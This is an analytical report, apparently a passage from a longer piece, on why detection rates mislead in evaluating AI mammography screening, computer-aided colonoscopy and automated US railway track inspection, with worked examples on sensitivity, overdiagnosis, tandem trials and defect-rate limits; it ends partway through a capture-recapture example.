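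The next screening round should help settle this. If AI brought diagnoses forward, the control group should catch up later, as the cancers its radiologists missed are found. If the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, much of the gap should remain. Lång and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "prevalence effect", in which the first round with a more sensitive method finds existing cancers that earlier screening missed, so detection jumps once and then levels off. The 29% increase may therefore be a poor guide to detection in a programme's fifth year with AI.

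### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

A much larger German study, PRAIM, also found a higher detection rate with AI, but the researchers had to do much more to make the comparison fair. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software from Vara, a company that employed some of the study's authors. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that prompted radiologists to reconsider if they passed a mammogram the AI had rated highly suspicious. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the software.

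The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing whether to use the AI software. Some read the normal mammograms with it and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for difficult cases. This gave the AI group more women at low risk, and Eisemann and colleagues say that it introduced "severe selection bias", so they changed their analysis plan. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability that its readers would use AI, based on who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

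| | AI, unadjusted | No AI, unadjusted | AI, weighted | No AI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubles the increase in detection, from about 8% to 17.6%. It also reverses the other two comparisons, since AI is associated with more recalls and a lower PPV in the raw figures but slightly fewer recalls and a higher PPV in the weighted ones. The adjustment was sensible, because the bias was real and the authors knew how it arose. They also ran a check with a placebo in place of the AI, which should show no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. However, its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could not rule out a remaining bias of around 10%. MASAI did not need this adjustment, because a random-number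 generator chose which women's mammograms the AI would score.

PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was in situ, while MASAI found an extra 1.4, of which about 0.4 was in situ. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8% in PRAIM, which was not statistically significant, and detection of the most aggressive grade fell by 29%. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet report interval cancers, so they could not calculate sensitivity. In earlier figures for the German programme, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* calls "detection rates", screening found about 70–72% of cancers, but nobody yet knows whether AI has raised that share.

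The safety net shows more directly what the AI contributed. Radiologists saw its alert for 2,233 women and changed their minds about 1,077. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 of those had cancer, a PPV of 38%. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. This is probably an overestimate, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them without help. They also don't yet know how many women had cancer among those whose alerts radiologists rejected.

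### Other trials in 2026

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further than MASAI by leaving some mammograms to the AI alone. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists had two-thirds fewer examinations to read and that the detection rate rose by 15%. Recalls also rose by nearly 15% and PPV stayed about the same, so false alarms must have risen by roughly 15% too. Each extra cancer found in AITIC therefore came with about as many false alarms as the ones radiologists were already finding, whereas the extra cancers found in MASAI came with almost no additional false alarms.

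Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, dealt with cancers that mammography may not show at all. Its investigators studied women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who also had an MRI. Using AI to select women for a better test avoids the limits of rereading the same mammogram.

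England has begun an even larger trial, EDITH. The NHS is recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million over three years. EDITH will invite fewer than the 1.1 million women needed to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers at Swedish rates, but England screens women only every three years, so missed cancers have longer to surface between rounds.

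## Colonoscopy: what the adenoma detection rate shows

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on its lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. The endoscopist usually removes polyps during the examination, so colonoscopy can prevent cancers as well as find them early. But many polyps would never have become cancer, so the number of polyps found is an even rougher guide to benefit than the number of finds in breast screening.

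Endoscopists miss 20–26% of adenomas in routine practice, and small and flat ones more often, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Developers built computer-aided detection (CADe) software to reduce these misses. A neural network trained on labelled colonoscopy images analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. The box appears while the endoscopist is still looking, so nobody can tell whether they would have found the polyp without it. Researchers therefore have to compare separate examinations to measure what the AI adds.

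The boxes are often false alerts. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 26–27 false alerts per colonoscopy, mostly brief ones set off by bowel contents or harmless features of the lining. Of the 13 Canadian endoscopists interviewed for the paper, most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software, partly because the alerts distracted them.

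### What the ADR leaves out

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It ranges from 7% to 53% among endoscopists, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps*. Patients of endoscopists with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so professional societies treat the ADR as a standard of quality.

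Like any detection rate, the ADR depends on prevalence as well as skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports an ADR of 35.6% among patients in Poland aged 60 or over and 14.8% among younger ones. An endoscopist with older patients will therefore tend to have a higher ADR.

The adenoma detection rate also counts a patient as a success if the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, even if they miss others. An endoscopist with a 60% chance of finding any given adenoma has a 94% chance of finding at least one of three.

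Two hypothetical endoscopists each examine 100 similar patients. In each group, 60 patients have no adenomas, 20 have one and 20 have three, for a total of 80 adenomas. Each doctor finds an adenoma in 14 of the 20 patients with one and in 18 of the 20 with three. Doctor A finds all three adenomas in those 18 patients, while Doctor B stops looking carefully after the first.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
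|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 32 | 32 |
| ADR | 32% | 32% |
| Adenomas found | 68 | 32 |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Adenomas missed | 12 | 48 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 60% |

Adenomas per colonoscopy, unlike the ADR, would show the difference between the two doctors. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* recommends that studies of AI report both measures.

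Neither measure accounts for how dangerous an adenoma is. A 2 mm adenoma counts as much as a 20 mm one, although those of 10 mm or more are the most likely to become cancer. Suppose Doctor A starts using AI and finds a tiny adenoma in four more patients. Doctor A's ADR rises from 32% to 36%, perhaps without preventing any cancers. If AI instead helps Doctor B find a second, much larger adenoma in each of four patients who already had one detected, Doctor B's ADR stays at 32%.

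The ADR also excludes polyps that are not adenomas, so it doesn't change when an endoscopist removes harmless ones or misses sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that can lead to cancer.

### Examining the same patient twice

To count misses, researchers run *tandem trials*, in which each patient has two colonoscopies, one straight after the other. The endoscopist removes the polyps found in the first examination, so any adenoma found in the second is one that the first missed. As *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* explains, most trials calculate

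*miss rate = adenomas found second / adenomas found in both examinations*

This underestimates the true miss rate, because both examinations miss some adenomas. If a second examination found three quarters of the adenomas that Doctors A and B left behind, it would find 9 of A's and 36 of B's. Their measured miss rates would be 12% and 53% instead of the true 15% and 60%, so the trial would still distinguish them easily.

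In the usual tandem trial of AI, researchers randomly assign patients to have the AI-assisted examination either first or second. *Third Eye?* describes such a trial by Wang and colleagues, in which the miss rate was 13.89% when the AI-assisted examination came first and 40.00% when the routine examination came first. In another trial, the rates were 15.5% and 32.4%, respectively. A US trial of 232 patients also found a lower miss rate with AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Colorectal Cancer*. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) gives pooled miss rates of 16.1% with AI and 35.3% without, a ratio of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.60).

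These figures exaggerate the difference because the two groups get different second examinations. The group that has the routine examination first then gets an AI-assisted one, which finds many of the lesions the first one missed. The other group gets a routine second examination, which finds fewer.

One can correct for this by assuming that the two examinations miss adenomas independently. Wang's two miss rates then imply that endoscopists found about 77% of adenomas with AI and 54% without. (With AI first, 23% of adenomas remain and the routine examination finds 54% of those, or 12.4% of the total. Dividing 12.4 by 77 + 12.4 gives the AI-first miss rate of 13.9%.) The corrected miss rates are about 23% with AI and 46% without, so AI halved the misses, whereas the published rates give a reduction of almost two thirds.

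Both corrected rates are probably still too low, since the errors are unlikely to be independent. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so both examinations may miss an adenoma hidden behind a fold. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* points out that the endoscopist may also behave differently the second time. In the US trial, the same endoscopist did both examinations and knew what the first had found.

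Tandem trials are the best evidence that AI reduces misses, but they count a missed 2 mm adenoma the same as a missed 20 mm one.

### What the randomised trials found

Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 colonoscopies. The results are as reported by Spadaccini and colleagues and by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. An "advanced" lesion has a size or structure that makes cancer more likely.

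| Per 1,000 colonoscopies | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 367 | 447 | +80 |
| Adenomas found | 780 | 980 | +200 |
| Patients with an advanced lesion found | 115 | 127 | +12 |
| Patients with a non-neoplastic polyp found | 288 | 340 | +52 |

The last row is the closest figure here to a count of false alarms. Non-neoplastic polyps have little or no potential to become cancer, but endoscopists remove nearly all polyps and send them to a laboratory. For each extra patient found to have an advanced lesion, about four extra patients were found to have a non-neoplastic polyp. The ratio is uncertain. The pooled relative increases, which weight some trials more than others, were 16% for advanced lesions (2% to 32%) and 11% for non-neoplastic polyps (4% to 19%). Applying these increases to the rates without AI gives about 18 extra patients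 with advanced lesions and 32 with non-neoplastic polyps, or fewer than two of the latter for each of the former.

The ADR rose by eight points, but the share of patients with an advanced lesion rose by only one or two, so the ADR alone would suggest a much larger benefit. The smaller gain is also open to dispute, because *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites another analysis of 48 trials that found no statistically significant improvement in detecting advanced adenomas with any of the products.

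Many of the extra finds in individual trials were small adenomas. In a 2019 trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, AI greatly increased the number of diminutive adenomas (5 mm or less) found, and it also increased detection of hyperplastic polyps, which almost never become cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, where the endoscopists already had high ADRs. AI significantly raised detection only among people who had tested positive for blood in their stools. Diminutive adenomas accounted for that rise, which meant more frequent follow-up colonoscopies.

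This resembles overdiagnosis in breast screening, although removing a small polyp is far less harmful than treating a breast cancer. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* cites an estimate that endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one cancer.

Results in everyday practice vary. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada to colonoscopy with or without AI, and analysed 497 of them. The ADR was 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without, and endoscopists found 0.66 adenomas per colonoscopy in both groups. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of several percentage points.

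*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a far larger study of the US Veterans Health Administration, in which facilities were randomly chosen to get the software. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, the study compared 42 equipped facilities with 97 others, and the odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% (15% to 28%) where AI was available. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), gives this as an ADR increase of four percentage points, half the pooled figure from the trials. Endoscopists could ignore the software or leave it off, which may explain some of the gap.

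### Why expert panels disagreed

In March 2025, two expert panels that had reviewed this evidence declined to recommend the tools. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) weakly recommended against routine use in their *BMJ* guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The AGA's panel made no recommendation for or against them. Later that year, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published the statement by Bretthauer and colleagues, which weakly recommends AI for screening and for follow-up of earlier polyps.

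None of the panels doubted that AI raises the ADR. Benjamin Lebwohl, an author of the AGA guideline, told reporters that the panel was confident AI would lead to more polyps removed and more colonoscopies, but less sure that it would reduce cancer, as Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* recounts. The trials had not measured cancers or deaths, so the BMJ and European panels relied on a simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years:

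| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| Extra people needing follow-up colonoscopies | – | 635 |

For every cancer prevented, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies. The model did not predict any increase in bleeding or bowel perforation.

The modellers who estimated 11 fewer cancers took the relationship between ADR and later cancer from a study of endoscopists and assumed that it also holds when AI raises ADR. This is a large assumption, because endoscopists with a naturally high ADR may also be better at finding large or awkwardly placed adenomas. If AI mainly helps find diminutive ones, the same rise in ADR should prevent fewer cancers. As a rough check, the pooled trials imply about 2,000 extra adenomas per 10,000 colonoscopies. If all of these were diminutive, and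 preventing one cancer takes more than 2,000 such removals, as estimated, removing them would prevent about one cancer. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how many of the extra adenomas are larger, and the trial evidence is weakest for larger adenomas.

A trial could replace the model, but researchers would need to follow about 200,000 people for ten years to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000.

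Foroutan and colleagues concluded that the benefits were small and highly uncertain, while many patients were likely to face the burdens, including more follow-up colonoscopies. The AGA panel made no recommendation, for similar reasons. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) quotes the panel on the "very low certainty of evidence" about outcomes and the close balance of good and bad effects. Shahnaz Sultan, who worked on both guidelines, was more specific in a press release quoted by Patient Care (2025): "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions." Sultan wants later versions to find polyps that are truly difficult for people to see. According to its page *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the AGA does accept the ADR as an important surrogate outcome and plans to revisit the question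 as evidence accumulates.

The European panel used the same trials and the same model, and voted 13 to 6 in favour of AI. The majority thought that most well-informed patients who have already decided to have a colonoscopy would want it, since a small chance of avoiding cancer or death matters more than extra follow-up and anxiety. The other six members thought the benefit was too small to justify those burdens.

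In terms of net benefit, the panels disagreed about how much extra follow-up is acceptable to prevent one cancer. A patient who would accept 58 people having extra follow-up to prevent one cancer should want the AI if the model is right, and one who would accept only 20 should decline it. Neither panel had good evidence about which kind of patient is more common. Bretthauer and colleagues say that the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of what patients want from AI in colonoscopy, and that both panels made their best guess. All three panels' positions are defensible, since their members knew the effect on the ADR fairly precisely but very little about the effect on cancer.

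### Does unaided skill decline?

The trials above compare colonoscopies with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead studied whether regular use of AI changes how endoscopists perform when it is switched off.

The researchers used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while endoscopists got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

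| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI.

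But a fall in ADR could also come from a fall in prevalence, the share of patients who have adenomas. If the endoscopists' skill had stayed the same, prevalence would have had to drop by about a fifth to produce these figures. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the examination hardly changed the result (an odds ratio of 0.69, compared with 0.70 unadjusted), so a change in the patients could explain the fall only if it involved something the researchers did not adjust for.

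The fall in ADR may be due to a change in the centres' workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers could not check whether they hurried because they had no data on how long each inspection took. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, since the two centres with the highest ADRs beforehand had the largest drops.

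It is also unclear whether the endoscopists missed anything dangerous. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 afterwards, so the fall in ADR may consist mostly of small adenomas. That would make it as hard to interpret as a rise in ADR that comes from finding more small adenomas. But they found too few advanced adenomas to be sure, and the confidence interval includes a drop of nearly half in the rate at which they found them.

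If the decline is real, it affects how one should read the randomised trials. In the later period, the ADR with AI was three points higher than without it, but three points lower than before the endoscopists had AI. (Neither difference was statistically significant.) Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials found a benefit partly because using AI had made endoscopists perform worse in the control group. This can't easily explain the Veterans result, because the control facilities there did not have the software. Their ADRs fell only slightly, while those at the equipped facilities rose.

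Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
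|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's adenoma detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a decline as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

However, this was not a true replication. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once endoscopists stop using AI. Their measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, and the fall in the Polish endoscopists' ADR may have come from detecting fewer of these. Experienced Norwegian endoscopists did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

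A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the Polish conditions. One hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its endoscopists worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. In 2,356 matched colonoscopies without AI, detection did not decline over the three years. It improved among endoscopists who started with an ADR of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the rest.

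The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not cause deskilling, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the software's developers were on the research team. Endoscopists may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. Researchers would need a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI to separate the two effects, and none of the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies had one.

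## US railway track: counting defects per 100 miles

Professional societies want endoscopists to have a high detection rate because it suggests that they look carefully, whereas the US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), wants a low one because it suggests that the track is in good condition. Since December 2025, the FRA has let railway companies send out human inspectors half as often, provided that machines find no more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles tested. The companies and the track workers' union cite defect counts that support opposite conclusions. Neither side has counted the defects that inspections missed, so sensitivity can't be calculated from their figures.

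### Measuring the shape of the track

Automated track inspection uses lasers, cameras and motion sensors on a locomotive or railcar to measure *track geometry*. Track geometry covers the distance between the rails (gauge), the difference in their heights (cross-level), how quickly that difference changes along the track (warp), and how far the rails stray sideways (alignment) or up and down (profile). The system flags any reading outside the legal limits. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) explains that some systems ride on ordinary trains without their own crew, so they can measure all the track those trains cover.

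This automated measurement need not involve a learned model, since a program can compare a gauge reading with a limit without any training data. The FRA's report associates machine learning with other tools, such as camera systems that identify track components or spot changes between two runs. Sensitivity and detection rates mean the same thing with or without machine learning, but a fixed limit is easier to check than a neural network's threshold.

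Each stretch of track belongs to a class with a maximum speed, and the limits are stricter for faster classes. The FRA now defines a geometry defect as a deviation so large that trains would have to slow to the speed of a lower class. A *multiclass* defect requires a drop of two or more classes.

Many dangerous conditions are not geometry defects. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the union says the machines can't detect a cracked rail, a rotting crosstie or vegetation growing into the path of trains. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, replies that if components stop working, the failure will show up in the geometry. That is plausible for crossties, although the warning may come late, but not for vegetation, which does not move the rails. The FRA's report concluded that no combination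 of available technologies could detect every defect covered by its rules, so human inspections were still necessary.

### The waiver of 5 December 2025

Federal rules require inspectors to check busier main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. The Association of American Railroads asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to reduce this to twice a month. The FRA (2025) instead allowed weekly checks, for five years, on track where machines measure the geometry at least monthly.

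A trained person must review the machine's data. Every flag counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous, and someone must then verify each defect in the field. The company must protect trains from multiclass defects as soon as the reviewer confirms them, and from all others within 24 hours. The AAR had asked for 48 and 72 hours. The company must also have no more than 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass defects per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, twice-weekly human inspections resume the following week and continue until the rate is back within the limit.

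The railroads could use the machines without permission, and all the largest ones already did. They needed permission only to reduce human inspections. Judge Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, therefore agreed with the FRA that the comparison should be between machines with the full schedule of human inspections and machines with a reduced schedule. Most public debate has instead compared machines with people.

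### The rival counts

BNSF, one of the largest US railways, supplied the figures most favourable to machines. In an earlier ruling, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Smith (2023) reported that BNSF had observed human inspectors detecting 0.01 defects per 100 miles and automated inspection detecting 4.54. The Hill adds that these figures cover two years of testing, and that the 4.54 came from a section of railway where BNSF combined automated inspection with fewer human inspections.

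The track inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division or BMWED, cites records that BNSF and Union Pacific submitted before they began using the waiver:

| | Found by people, all types | Found by people, geometry only | Found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The union reported that BNSF's inspectors found ten times as many defects as its machines, but BNSF reported that its machines found 454 times as many defects per 100 miles as its inspectors. Both counts could be accurate because they measure different things.

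People and machines differ most in the types of defect they find. Only 2% of the defects that BNSF's inspectors found were geometry defects, and the machines do not measure most of the others, such as bad fasteners and ties. Among geometry defects alone, machines found 4.6 times as many as people on BNSF and 2.2 times as many on Union Pacific. According to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, the union agreed that automated cars found more defects, but said this was no reason to cut human inspections, which cover a broader range of conditions.

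On BNSF, people found at least 42 multiclass defects, the most serious kind of geometry defect, while machines found 10. If inspectors reached those 42 before a machine did, serious defects can develop between machine runs, and fewer human visits would leave them in place for longer. If machines had already passed over them without flagging them, the machines are missing the geometry defects that matter most. Either explanation supports the union's case, and this is the best evidence in its figures. It would be stronger if the union had reported when a machine last passed over each of the 42.

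The number of passes also affects BNSF's comparison. Suppose 100 miles of track develops 24 geometry defects a year, and either a machine or a person would find all of them. A machine that runs monthly covers 1,200 miles a year and finds 2.0 defects per 100 miles inspected. A person who inspects twice a week covers 10,400 miles and finds 0.23. Both have 100% sensitivity, but the machine's rate is almost nine times as high because the person covers the same track more often. Smith's ruling does not specify whether BNSF counted miles of track or miles inspected. If BNSF counted miles inspected, the difference in passes could explain a factor of about nine, leaving machines ahead by a factor of about 50. BNSF is probably right that machines find far more geometry defects, but the 454-to-1 ratio does not measure how much more sensitive they are.

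Smith also reports an FRA finding that machines identified 200 defects for every one that visual inspection identified. That ratio can't come from the same data, because 4.54 against 0.01 implies a ratio of at least 300, even allowing for rounding.

BMWED notes that the same defects appear in the records over several inspection cycles, so a machine's total may count one defect several times. It also notes that inspectors found defects on track that a machine had covered days or weeks earlier. The machine may have missed some of these, but others may have developed later or be of types it doesn't measure.

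BMWED's best-known statistic, that machines can detect only 26% of track defects, has a similar problem. BMWED also describes the other 74% as a share of the defects that *human inspectors identified*. That share excludes every defect the inspectors missed, many of which are likely to be geometry deviations too small to see.

### When a falling rate counts as success

Smith's 2023 ruling lists the machines' high detection rate as a benefit, and then cites a falling defect rate as evidence that BNSF's programme succeeded. The two claims are compatible, because a sensitive machine finds many defects at first, the company repairs them, and later runs find fewer. But the rate would also fall if the machine became less sensitive or ran over the same track more often.

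Figures that McBeth (2021) gave North Dakota's legislature on behalf of BNSF show how much the number of runs can matter. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Miles tested | Defects per 100 miles | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 9,380 | 12.33 | 1,157 |
| 14,057 | 5.33 | 749 |
| 23,212 | 2.32 | 539 |

The rate fell by 81%, but the number of defects found fell by only 53%. If defects develop at a steady pace and the company repairs each one it finds, doubling the number of runs halves the number of defects present at each run. If the extra miles were all repeat runs over the same track, they alone would have reduced the rate from 12.33 to about 5.0. The rest of the fall could reflect better track, which may well be due to BNSF's maintenance.

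Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* reports a similar result from an industry analysis of test programmes on six railways. The rate fell from 3.08 defects per 100 miles before automated inspection to 0.24 during the programmes. The starting figure is about 300 times the 0.01 that BNSF gave for human inspection, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

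### What the second weekly inspection adds

The waiver's effect on safety depends largely on the defects that only people can find. Under the old schedule, an inspector passes every three and a half days on average. If inspectors have a 50% chance of spotting a particular cracked joint bar on each visit, it will remain in place for just over five days on average. With one visit a week, the average rises to ten and a half days, and halving the visits doubles the average wait whatever the inspectors' sensitivity.

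The companies argue that fewer routine inspections would free inspectors to focus on switches and other equipment that the machines can't check. The Hill reports that Norfolk Southern saw improvements in such areas during an 18-month test. The union argues that inspectors who see the same track twice a week notice subtle changes. Both effects are plausible, but neither side has measured how large its claimed effect is.

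The earlier test programmes provide limited evidence on whether human inspections can be safely reduced. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Inspection Test Program* (2021) reported no derailments related to track geometry on any test territory. But the machines measure only geometry, and the worry about fewer human inspections concerns other kinds of defects. Several companies also never reduced human inspections below the legal minimum during the tests. In its waiver letter, the FRA says that data from a railway that makes no reduction can't show that reductions are safe.

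### A detection rate as a legal limit

In its letter, the FRA describes preventing derailments caused by track as the waiver's most important potential benefit. It treats a rate above either limit as a sign that the company is not maintaining its track properly. The limits match those in BNSF's older waiver. The FRA also rejected an AAR proposal to let companies miss the targets for two months in a row before human inspections returned.

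The Federal Railroad Administration (2018) had already used detection rates this way for BNSF's first test programme. It started from a baseline of 6.95 "unprotected red tags" per 100 miles and set targets of 5.0 and then 4.8 for successive phases.

Since a detection rate is prevalence (here, defects present per 100 miles) times sensitivity, the limit tracks the condition of the track only while the machine's sensitivity stays the same. Here are three hypothetical railways:

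| | Defects present per 100 miles | Machine's sensitivity | Found | Missed | Human inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway A | 2.0 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | Once a week |
| Railway B | 3.0 | 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | Twice a week |
| Railway C | 3.0 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | Once a week |

Railways B and C have equally bad track. B's good machine finds enough defects to bring back the second weekly human inspection. C's poor machine misses so many that C stays under the limit and gets fewer human inspections, although it needs them more. BNSF's own figures show the same tension, because the 4.54 defects per 100 miles that it cited in the machines' favour would be more than twice the limit.

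A company can also lower its rate by running the machine more often. Track that develops 48 geometry defects per 100 miles a year would have about 4 at each monthly run, which is over the limit. With two runs a month, it would have about 2 at each run and pass. The benefit is real, since each defect would stay in place for half as long, but the track would be deteriorating just as fast.

Averaging can hide bad track too. The FRA lets each company choose how to group its lines when calculating the rate. BNSF put almost 24,000 miles of track into two territories, North and South, while Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles into ten groups. Suppose a group has 5,000 miles of good track with 1 defect per 100 miles and 200 miles of bad track with 20 defects per 100 miles. The overall rate is 1.7, so even the bad track gets only one human inspection a week.

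Because the defect limits depend on speed, a company could also reduce its defect count without repairing any track by lowering the speed limit just before a run and restoring it afterwards. The FRA forbids this and can ask for records of the repairs. It does encourage companies to slow trains on track they know is bad, as long as the restriction stays until they repair the track.

Other safeguards relate more directly to whether the machines work. The equipment must meet technical standards, and companies must record whether it was working during each run. They must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours. The FRA will publish the companies' monthly reports, and it can pause the waiver if its own inspectors' findings differ greatly from a company's. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of unions that opposes any cut in human inspections, called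 these reporting rules the minimum acceptable but stronger than those in BNSF's older waiver.

Constant sensitivity is a reasonable assumption for lasers that compare distances with fixed limits, more so than for a neural network that its developer keeps retraining. But the monthly figures can't be used to test this assumption, because field verification covers only the defects the machine reports. It identifies false alarms, but nobody checks the remaining track for defects the machine missed.

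### Estimating misses from two inspections

Two inspections of the same track make it possible to estimate how many defects a machine misses without knowing the total. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the track has *N* defects. Inspection A finds *a* of them, inspection B finds *b*, and *m* are found by both. If the inspections miss defects independently, then A finds the same share of B's defects as it does of all defects:

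*m / b = a / N = A's sensitivity*

Likewise, B's sensitivity is *m / a*. Rearranging the equation gives the total number of defects, *N = a × b / m*.

For example, a railway's machine covers 3,000 miles and flags 60 real defects, or 2.0 per 100 miles. The next day, before any repairs, an FRA car covers the same track and finds 50 defects, including 40 of the railway's 60.

| | FRA car finds it | FRA car misses it |
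|---|---|---|
| Railway's machine finds it | 40 | 20 |
| Railway's machine misses it | 10 | 5 (estimated) |

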